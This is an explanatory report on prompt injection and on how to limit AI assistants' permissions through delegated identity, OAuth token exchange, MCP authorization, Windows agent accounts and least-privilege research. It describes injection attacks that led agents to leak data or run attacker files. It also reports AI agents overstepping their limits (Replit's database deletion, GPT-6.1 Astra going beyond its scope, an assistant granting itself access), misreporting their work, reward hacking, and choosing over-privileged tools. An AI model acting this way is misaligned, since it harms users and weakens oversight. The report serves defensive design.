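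An assistant is also harder to hold accountable than an employee. Dana knows she could lose her job over a leak, a deterrent that doesn't apply to an assistant. She could also show investigators the message afterwards and explain why she believed it. In EchoLeak, the hidden instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee saw at most what looked like a broken image. If the assistant uses Dana's token, the file service's records will show that she opened the folder.

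The company gave Dana her permissions with these other controls in place, including her training, her colleagues and her fear of embarrassment. An assistant that uses her token gets the same permissions without those controls. People can be fooled too, which is a good reason to review how much Dana can open, but it doesn't make her current access safe for software that strangers can address directly.

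### How often attacks now succeed

A better objection is that models have become much more resistant to prompt injection since the first demonstrations. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures from the system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts.

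Anthropic developed this test with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. TechFeed reports that the test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface. The attacks are therefore probably more varied than those on a vendor's private list, although Anthropic published these results about its own product.

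Results also depend heavily on the setting, so a single percentage for a model means little unless it comes with the setting and the number of tries the attacker had. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes tests of Opus 4.8 in a web browser. With extended reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the model alone, and 0.5% succeeded with Anthropic's other safeguards added. For the earlier Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, attackers broke through 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

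Gray Swan has since published independent results for many companies' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it updated in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the extremes, with testers compromising Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tracker's change log refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so these figures may not be comparable with those from July.

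| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, without safeguards | 1 | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed scenarios | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed scenarios | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
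| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed scenarios | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. This result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% if real attacks resemble those in the test, but attackers have a strong incentive to devise different ones.

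*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) shows what can happen then. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product that succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of trials.

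Rehberger's attack contained no harmful command for a detector to find. He built a website that refused Claude Code's normal request for a page, so Claude Code tried a different tool, which downloaded a compressed folder. It sensibly wrote its own short script rather than run a program in the folder, but it ran the script inside the folder, where the script loaded a file he had prepared. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, and the commissioned test may well have been accurate for the attacks it included. *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise states that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which means they can no longer be used to distinguish a good defence from a slightly better one.

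Even a low, reliably measured attack success rate can add up to a large risk over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 500 attempts, that probability is about 92% if p is 0.5%, and about 63% at Opus 5's rate of 0.2%. An attacker could make 500 attempts by sending one email to each employee of a medium-sized company.

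Independence is an illustrative assumption, and the evidence suggests it is too pessimistic for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100 in Gray Swan's test of that older model. Independent attempts would give about 38% at ten and 99% at 100. Apparently, nearly every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds early.

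However, correlation between attempts does not reduce the average damage. If 500 emails each have a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 2.5, whether or not the outcomes are related. With correlated outcomes, the company would get through more campaigns unharmed, but when an email did work, it would work against many employees' assistants at once.

Determined attackers also make far more than 500 attempts. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's defences 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Gray Swan uses its contests to collect other ways of talking models out of their rules as well as prompt injections, so this is not an injection rate, but the number of messages suggests how much effort a prize can attract. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine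 an attack before it works. These logs can miss attempts, since an injected email that the model ignores may produce no failed call.

The expected loss from attacks is roughly the number of attempts times the success rate times the value of what a successful attempt exposes. Better models are well worth having, but they address only part of that loss. Within 15 attempts, the success rate against Opus 5 was almost two-thirds lower than against Opus 4.8. Removing the assistant's access to the salary folder would eliminate the direct loss of that folder, whichever model Dana's company uses, and the assistant doesn't need the folder for an errand about a delivery.

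### Overreach without an attacker

An assistant can also misuse its user's authority when nobody has tried to trick it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's AI agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission. Lemkin was entitled to delete his own database, so a rule limiting the agent to his permissions would have allowed the command. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, a limit that applies even when the model disregards an instruction.

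More capable models still have this problem. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe. Neither report gives a rate, and OpenAI never released the model in that form, so they are weak evidence of how often released assistants overreach.

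Mint also describes a trade-off behind the decision. OpenAI had reduced what it calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Users want persistence because an assistant that stops at the first error isn't much help. But when a persistent assistant is blocked, it will try another way, as Claude Code did when Rehberger's server refused its first request. The more permissions it has, the more ways it can find. If Thursday is full, Dana's assistant might cancel a meeting to make room for the delivery, and the calendar service would accept the change because Dana is allowed to cancel her own meetings.

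Gray Swan measures a related fault, called reward hacking, by counting how often models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, iAfrica reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating differs from exceeding one's authority, since a model can fake a test result without touching anything forbidden. Still, the range suggests that training can greatly reduce shortcuts, but that a company cannot assume it has done so in a given model. Gemini 4 Argon's strong resistance to injected instructions would not show that it avoids shortcuts, because a model can ignore strangers' instructions and still go too far on its user's behalf.

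The assistant might not tell Dana that it had overreached. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and had not done. Dana would have to check what the assistant told her against the records of the mail, calendar and file services. If the assistant used her token for everything, those records would list its actions and hers under the same name.

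## Acting for a user under a separate identity

Those records would be easier to use if the assistant had its own name, because the company could then tell whether Dana or the assistant took each action. The company could register the assistant as a principal, much as it registers a new employee, and have each service record both names when the assistant works for Dana. Whether to give the assistant less access than Dana is a separate decision.

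### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. In impersonation, the assistant presents a token that identifies only the user, Dana, so the file service cannot tell the assistant from her within the rights the token covers. In delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both Dana, whose rights are in use, and the assistant, which is using them.

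Suppose the personnel office finds that someone opened the salary folder at 14:06 on Wednesday, while Dana was in a meeting. If her assistant opened it under her identity (impersonation), the log contains only her name, and she has to convince her employer that it wasn't her. If the assistant used its own identity (delegation), the log lists it as acting for Dana. The investigators don't yet know why it opened the folder, but they know which application's records to ask for.

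The difference can be smaller in practice because a token may carry an identifier for the application that requested it. A service that logs this identifier can distinguish the assistant's requests from Dana's even under impersonation.

Either method can also grant broad or narrow access. Jones and colleagues note that a system can limit impersonation in scope or time, or to a single use. But a delegation token could cover everything Dana can open. An assistant that impersonates her but can read only one email thread is much less dangerous than one that uses its own name and can read all her files.

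### The intersection rule

To limit breadth, a company can use an intersection rule, under which the assistant may do only what the user, the assistant's own grant and the current task all allow:

effective permissions = user ∩ assistant's grant ∩ task

The symbol ∩ stands for the items that sets have in common. For Dana's errand, the three sets might be:

- User = {read supplier's thread, reply to supplier, read calendar, read other mail, cancel meetings, open salary folder}
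- Assistant's grant = {read supplier's thread, reply to supplier, read calendar, read other mail, open carriers' contracts}
- Task = {read supplier's thread, reply to supplier, read calendar}

The assistant's grant includes the contracts because the purchasing manager uses the same assistant, but Dana cannot open them. The grant and Dana's own permissions have four items in common: the thread, the reply, the calendar and her other mail. The task doesn't require her other mail, so the assistant is left with three permissions. An instruction hidden in the supplier's email could no longer make the assistant open the salary folder or search her old correspondence.

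The result here is the same as the task's set, but the other two sets are still needed because the task's set is the least reliable of the three. Software or a person has to work it out from a sentence in ordinary language. If it wrongly includes the salary folder, the assistant still cannot open the folder, because the grant does not include it. If Dana asks about a penalty clause in a carrier's contract, the task and the grant both include the contracts, but the request fails because she does not have access to them herself. A permission added to one set by mistake has no effect unless the other two also contain it.

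Under the intersection rule, a permission missing from any one set blocks the action, so refusals are more common. The rule also weakens the argument that an assistant should match its user's permissions because a second set of rules would eventually conflict with the first. The grant can only take access away, so a conflict leads to a refusal rather than a leak. If the personnel office removes Dana from the salary folder's list at noon, her assistant loses access too, and nobody has to edit the grant.

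An assistant may need to write to an activity log that Dana, the user, must not be able to change, much as Hardy's compiler needed to write to its statistics file. The assistant should use a token that names both itself and Dana for anything Dana asked for, but write to the log on its own behalf, with a token that names only the assistant.

Usually no single system holds all three sets. The file service has the access-control list, the authorization server has the assistant's grant, and the application has Dana's request. Applying the rule therefore depends on protocols that pass this information between them.

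### Exchanging the user's token

In a token exchange, the assistant's application sends the authorization server Dana's token as the "subject token" and the assistant's own as the "actor token". It also names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Dana. Her token can help with this by carrying a statement called "may_act", which names a party that she or her company has authorized. If the server agrees, it issues a new token. Part of the token for reading her mail might look like this:

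```
{
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-17" },
  "aud": "https://mail.company.example",
  "scope": "mail.read"
}
```

The top-level "sub" is Dana, "act" is the assistant, and "aud" is the service that should accept the token. These tokens can expire quickly, and the one in the standard's example lasts a minute.

The mail service may consider both names when it decides whether to comply, and it could require that Dana and the assistant each have access, but the standard doesn't require it to. If the service checks only Dana's name, the assistant can use all of her access within the scope, and the assistant's separate identity will affect only the log.

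Token exchange doesn't guarantee delegation either. The actor token is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. A company buying an assistant "with token exchange" should ask to see the token the mail service receives.

A request for several services at once can be broader than it looks. If the application asks for "read" and "write" at both the mail and calendar services, it requests all four combinations, including permission to change the calendar. Using a separate exchange for each service avoids this.

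### One action on one resource

A scope such as "mail.send" lets the assistant write to anyone. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a way to request narrower permissions. Its main example is a request to pay €123.50 to a named merchant's account, where a scope might only specify "payments". The request is a structured list, and each entry can specify the type of access, the actions, the location, the kinds of data and a particular resource's identifier. A service can define more fields.

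For Dana's errand, one entry could allow reading the supplier's thread, identified by its number. Another could allow sending one message, only to the supplier's address, if the mail service has defined fields for recipients and message counts. The authorization server has to reject any field it does not recognise, so a misspelled limit produces an error. If the server ignored the field, the assistant would get a broader permission than anyone requested.

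The intersection rule requires a system to compare two such requests, which is difficult. Suppose Dana's grant contains "write" and the task needs "read". A program that compares the words finds nothing in common, but in some services "write" includes "read", so the correct answer is "read". Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standardized way to compare two arbitrary requests, because each service gives the fields its own meaning. The designers of each service have to supply the rules. Dana's sets above avoid the problem only because no permission in them includes another.

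An assistant also has to know which fields a service accepts. In the draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (June 2026) notes that the existing standard gives applications no way to look this up and proposes one. For now, detailed requests work better with services a company has connected in advance than with those an assistant comes across during its work.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

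The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an assistant that reaches its tools over the web gets a token for each server. The client first sends a request without a token. The tool server rejects it and should list the scopes the client needs. The client then asks the authorization server for a token and must name the tool server it will use the token with. The tool server must check that any token it receives was meant for it. A malicious calendar server therefore could not use the token from Dana's client to read her mail through another server that follows these rules.

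Authorization is optional in the protocol, and a server program running on Dana's computer may instead take its credentials from the local environment. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such programs run with the same privileges as the client, which are often Dana's.

If the assistant later needs more than its token allows, the tool server should refuse the request and list the missing scopes. The client then asks for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. Tabata presents this as useful for long tasks, where an assistant discovers what it needs as it goes. However, it can conflict with least privilege by leaving the assistant with permissions it no longer needs. If Dana's assistant needs to read her calendar on Monday, send mail on Tuesday and change files on Wednesday, it may hold all three permissions by Wednesday. The client can start each task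 by requesting a narrower token, but the procedure for adding scopes doesn't include a step for dropping them when a task ends.

Many tool servers rely on other services for their data. A scheduling server, for example, might fetch Dana's appointments from the company's calendar service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the easiest way to do this, which is to forward the token that the assistant presented. The protocol calls this token passthrough. The scheduling server must instead use a separate token issued by the calendar service's own authorization server.

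*Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. Either server may limit how many requests a client can make or check requests for suspicious patterns, and a forwarded token can bypass those controls. The calendar service's log may show the wrong party as the source of the request, which makes an investigation harder. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

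The ban does not specify whose authority the second token should represent. TianPan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), written before the July revision, criticizes the protocol for forbidding forwarding while leaving implementers to devise their own way of acting for the user. The July text requires a separate token but does not require it to identify Dana. A scheduling server could comply by using one account of its own for everybody, which would bring back the shared service account and its excess access. Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues designed partly for this case, is a better fit. It lets a server trade the token it received for another that it can use at a service behind it.

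### When one assistant hands work to another

Dana's assistant might pass the question about Thursday to a scheduling assistant that another team runs. It should pass on permission to read her calendar and nothing else. Surapani and colleagues describe delegation in a well-formed system as "monotonically attenuating", which means that authority can shrink at each handover but never grow. The intersection rule extends to this case:

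second assistant's permissions = first assistant's permissions ∩ second assistant's grant ∩ smaller task

Dana's assistant may read the thread, reply to the supplier and read her calendar. It asks the scheduling assistant to read the calendar. The scheduling assistant's own grant lets it read calendars and cancel meetings, but for this task it may only read Dana's calendar, because Dana's assistant has no permission to cancel meetings and so can't pass it on. The scheduling assistant may still cancel meetings when a manager asks it to.

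Token exchange can record the chain of actors by nesting "act" entries, with the current actor outermost. This record doesn't itself reduce authority. An authorization server may issue a narrower token at each exchange, but the standard leaves this to the server's policy. The standard requires the service at the end of the chain to base its decision on Dana, the rest of the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If an assistant that the company distrusts took part two steps earlier, the calendar service can see this in the token but should not refuse the request because of it.

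The history may also be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* points out that the entries for earlier steps have no integrity protection of their own. Someone with two genuine tokens could combine steps from both into a chain of delegation that never took place. A signature on the whole token lets a service check who issued it, but the service must still trust the issuer to have recorded the earlier steps correctly. Separate signatures for each step would let the service check those records itself.

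When a delegation chain crosses company boundaries, the systems involved may describe the acting party differently. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) says that existing standards provide building blocks but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. His proposal is an individual draft, so companies can't yet count on their partners supporting it.

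Even when each delegation in a chain correctly narrows permissions, it doesn't control the text that comes back up the chain. The scheduling assistant might read a meeting invitation with hidden instructions and include them in its answer to Dana's assistant, which has more permissions. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues use one diagram to show who gave authority to whom and another to show where information came from and where it can go. Limits on delegation cover the first diagram. Surapani and colleagues also identify limits on aggregation as one of the main unsolved problems in the field. For example, five assistants might each read one harmless part of a confidential plan and report to a sixth, which would then have the whole plan.

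### Windows agent accounts

Microsoft has built a separate identity for assistants into Windows. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, October 2025) introduced the design with Copilot Actions, a feature that clicks and types to work with a user's applications and files. The agent runs under its own standard account, so the system can distinguish its work from the user's. Users share files with the agent as they would with someone else who uses the same computer, and they can withdraw that access.

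The rules for the preview in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) correspond closely to the intersection rule. An agent must never receive permissions, including administrative rights, that the person who started it doesn't have. Within that limit, it can get access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, but doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

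In the first version, turning on the setting made all six folders available to agents that needed them. An update in December 2025 added a choice for each agent: always allow access, ask every time, or never allow it. The choice applies to all six folders as a group. Agents can also open any folder that every signed-in user can open.

Permission to use the six folders gives the agent broad access. Most people keep their own work in these folders, even though they exclude much of the machine, including the hidden folders where applications keep their settings. Dana's copy of last year's budget may well be in Documents. Files from strangers arrive in Downloads, so an agent may read hidden instructions there while it has permission to read and change private files in the other folders.

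Microsoft has since extended the idea to a service that runs agents on rented computers in its data centres. Each agent has an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts, and audit logs separate its actions from people's, according to Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (2026). In June 2026 Microsoft also previewed Microsoft Execution Containers, which confine agents on a user's own computer. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that an agent in an isolated session has either a local identity or one backed by Entra, and that Windows attributes everything the agent does to that identity. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that Microsoft planned at that stage to support only sessions that nobody interacts with.

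Windows 11's containers for AI agents became generally available on 7 October 2026. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* (2026) explains that an ordinary program has the rights of whichever account starts it, whereas an agent in a session container works through a separate Windows account. The agent also has its own desktop and clipboard. A lighter type, the process container, confines code that needs no desktop.

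Developers now list the files, applications and networks an agent may use, and the agent cannot change the list. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* gives the example of an agent that edits a website's code and can open the project's files but not the user's personal documents, which is much narrower access than six folders. But developers have a reason to request more access than an agent needs, because a missing permission stops their product from working and an extra one usually goes unnoticed. Administrators will be able to set their own limits on process containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, but this was not ready at the October release.

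Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft had postponed the Entra controls that separate an agent's activity from an employee's. A separate local account can still identify the agent on one computer, but a security team investigating hundreds of computers would want the agent to appear under the same identity in all of the team's records.

A Windows account also controls only what the agent can do on the computer. If the agent opens Dana's mailbox with a token that identifies only her, the mail service treats the agent as Dana. The same task can then involve delegation on her laptop and impersonation elsewhere.

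### Official guidance on the grant

In July 2026 Microsoft published general advice for companies that run agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, a written purpose and a named human owner. The identity should stay the same across tasks so that the company can manage it, but any extra privileges should expire when the work that needed them ends. Roles should match small pieces of work, such as summarising labelled documents or drafting a support ticket. Reading and writing should have separate roles, and deleting or exporting data should need further approval.

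Microsoft's advice describes how an agent's permissions become too broad. A team gives the agent a broad reading role because that is quick and the job looks harmless. Later the team members want the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add write permission, again more than the job requires, and nobody redesigns the role. Access to mail, files, support tickets and a code repository may also each look reasonable, but together they let an agent combine information in ways that no one approved. Microsoft therefore recommends reviewing an agent's permissions as a whole, whereas the intersection rule tests each permission separately.

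Microsoft asks that the log record the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time, the user the agent acted for, and an identifier that connects the steps of one job. With these fields, the personnel office could trace the 14:06 visit to the salary folder to the request that led to it. A log of the model's answers alone would not be enough, because the answers might not mention the folder.

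The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed design principles for agent identity. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, a designer of business AI products, says NIST recommends separating the component that decides what to attempt from the one that decides what is allowed.

Vuppala's testing shows why that separation is useful. His team built an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried within seconds to grant the access itself, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. In the design he recommends, the assistant's connection can only check who has access, and a separate service holds the permission to change it. The application can then refuse the assistant's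 attempt, whether it was prompted by a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning.

### A correct token for an unwanted action

The tester in that story did want the access, which shows that a user's wish does not authorize a request. A request can also be fully authorized without the user having wanted it.

Suppose the company has set up access correctly for Dana's errand. The assistant has its own identity, and its token lets it read one thread and her calendar and send one reply to the supplier. This time the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to confirm a 10% price increase. The assistant replies that Thursday is fine and that the new price is agreed. Dana never agreed to a price, but the token is valid, the recipient is permitted, and the log correctly lists the assistant as acting for her.

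A more detailed permission would not easily prevent this. Rich Authorization Requests work well for payments because the amount and payee describe nearly everything that matters about a payment. An email's text is most of what matters about it, and a field for the recipient's address doesn't limit the text. Asking Dana to approve the reply would give some evidence of what she wanted, if she read it carefully.

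A separate identity would have done little to stop EchoLeak if Copilot still had access to all of the employee's mail and files. But it would have helped investigators work out what happened and how far it went, because the records would have shown Copilot's name next to the employee's.

They could then have disabled Copilot's identity without locking the employee out of her own account, and a company can do this for every user of an assistant at once. However, Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so cancelling Dana's original token may leave the assistant's token working until it expires. Microsoft advises companies to practise shutting agents down and to check that the shutdown invalidates their tokens. If each token lasts a minute, an assistant that can no longer get new ones has at most a minute of access left, though that may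 be enough for an attack as fast as SearchLeak.

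## Limiting permissions to the task

Of the three sets in the intersection rule, the task's set usually narrows an assistant's access the most and is the hardest to get right. The file service already keeps a list of who may open what, and an administrator can write down the assistant's grant once, but nobody keeps a list of what a particular task, such as an errand about a delivery, requires.

### The smallest sufficient set

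Call a set of permissions sufficient for a task if the assistant can complete the task with it. Least privilege for the task is a sufficient set with nothing to spare:

P is minimal for task t if P is sufficient for t, and P without p is insufficient for every permission p in P

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition based on actions. Each request has a minimal set of tool calls and messages to other agents, including their arguments, and any action outside that set is a privilege escalation. By this standard, an assistant that opens the salary folder during the delivery errand escalates its privileges, even though Dana may open the folder herself.

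A task can have more than one minimal set of permissions. To find out whether Thursday works, Dana's assistant could read either her calendar or the warehouse's delivery schedule. Her calendar for that day may include a doctor's appointment, while the schedule might list every customer. Choosing between them requires ranking permissions by the harm they could do, which always involves judgment.

The set of permissions a task needs is also hard to know in time. Ji and colleagues assume that an oracle supplies it and acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. What the assistant needs depends partly on what it reads. If the supplier proposes the same arrangement as in March, the assistant needs the correspondence from March, which nobody could have predicted from Dana's request.

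Requests are also vague. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find room in her calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting existing events. Deleting events might be the only way if the week is full, but the user may have wanted the agent only to look for a free time.

Ordinary credentials grant far more access than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. If the user connects it with a classic access token that has the "repo" scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can access. Summarising one project's open issues takes only two read-only tools in one repository. Security researchers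 have reported an attack that exploited this excess access. Instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

GitHub also offers tokens with narrower permissions, and the attack would have failed if the assistant's token could only read one repository. But the assistant would need permission to change code if the user then asked it to repair a broken build, and a later request might involve a different project. Someone would have to issue a new token each time, and people rarely limit permissions this carefully even for software that always does the same job. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

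### Four places to set a limit

A system can restrict which tools the model sees, which calls it may make, what arguments those calls may contain, and how much data comes back. For Dana's errand, each further restriction leaves less for an instruction hidden in the supplier's email to exploit:

| Restriction | Example for Dana's errand | What a hidden instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Reading mail, reading the calendar, sending mail | Send any of her mail to anyone |
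| Allowed calls | As above, but only one message sent | Send one message, with any content, to anyone |
| Arguments | Only the supplier's thread, Thursday's date and the supplier's address | Tell the supplier whom Dana is meeting on Thursday |
| Returned data | Busy times only, without names or subjects | Change the wording of the reply |

An assistant that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) propose keeping such tools off the model's list until the task needs them. Their software gives each tool a risk level and searches for a chain of tools that leads to the user's goal. It scores each chain by length plus a penalty for risky steps, so it may choose a longer chain of harmless steps over a short one that includes a deletion. Even when the task needs a risky tool,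 the tool stays hidden until a trusted step has established the condition for using it. Dana's assistant would see the sending tool only after a separate check had confirmed the supplier's address.

Hiding high-risk tools until a condition is met eliminated injected calls to them on a benchmark that Iyer and Suresh Babu built, and tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection collapsed when injected text could set the condition. It also depends on the application refusing any call to a hidden tool, because a model can write the name of a tool that isn't on its list. Once the sending tool is visible, hiding tools doesn't prevent the model from sending something to the wrong recipient.

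Ordinary scopes don't limit a call's arguments, so they can't control the recipient. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated calls that used the right tool with a different amount or recipient, and all of them passed a scope check.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Giving the assistant broad permissions and relying on the model to use no more than it needs would be simpler. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models show this restraint. They generated 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario has a request and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three use ordinary permissions, and three use more authority than the task requires. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers discarded ambiguous cases.

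In one scenario, a user wants to change the manager listed for an employee. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual notifications and audit log. One of the more powerful tools bypasses both by writing directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a server down for maintenance, but a second call succeeds. The model has up to five turns. Yang and colleagues count the model's choice as over-privileged if it uses a more powerful tool while it still has an ordinary one left to try.

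Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool instead of an ordinary one in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors often triggered the switch. GPT-5.2 started with a more powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The test guarantees errors, so its rates are probably higher than they would be with working tools.

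The count is also lenient because it leaves out any powerful tool that a model uses after all three ordinary tools have failed once, even though repeating any of those calls would have worked. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) pointed this out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and reran the scenarios on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas notes about response times in the same format did not reduce them. On most models, though, the notes mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed.

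Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege helped further. With both changes, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. In nearly half of the scenarios, the model still either used one or didn't finish.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it restraint with its tools. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its refusal rate on a safety test rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege cut the rate of over-privileged choices for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%. Newer models may do better than those tested, but models differ so much that a company would need to measure a model's behaviour before relying on it. Enforcement outside the model doesn't depend on which model the company uses.

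### Choosing from the scopes a service offers

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes the smallest set of permissions a task needs from the OAuth scopes that services already have. The system sits between the assistant and the user's accounts and holds the credentials, so the model never has them. It groups each service's operations by the scopes that permit them and ranks the groups, treating those with more operations as more sensitive.

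When a request arrives, the assistant submits a plan of the tool calls it expects to make. MiniScope then looks for the least sensitive combination of groups that covers the plan. It treats this as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with whole-number choices. A simplified version for Dana's mail would be:

minimise the total weight of the chosen groups, so that at least one chosen group allows each planned call

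Suppose the mail service has a "read" scope for searching and opening messages, a "send" scope for sending them, and a "full" scope for all three operations plus deleting. If each scope's weight is the number of operations it allows, the weights are 2, 1 and 4. Dana's errand requires searching, opening and sending. The "full" scope allows all three but has a weight of 4, while "read" and "send" together have a total weight of 3, so the program chooses those two scopes and the assistant can't delete anything.

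MiniScope starts with no permissions and prompts the user to approve each group of permissions that a plan requires, much as a phone app requests access to the camera. It then checks every tool call against the approved groups and forwards permitted calls with the user's real credentials.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models reached 70–83% optimality and open models 20–34%. MiniScope increased running time by 1–7%. Its solver also identified six real connectors that had more permissions than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of cases needed the user's confirmation, depending on the type of user.

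However, these are only the minimum permissions for the assistant's plan, and Zhu and colleagues treat the model that writes the plan as untrusted. If an injected instruction adds the salary folder to the plan, the solver will find the smallest scope that opens it, and the folder will stay closed only if Dana refuses. MiniScope also can't grant permissions narrower than the scopes a service offers. Once Dana has approved "send", the assistant can write to anyone, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't directly stop extra calls within an approved scope.

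### Rules about individual calls

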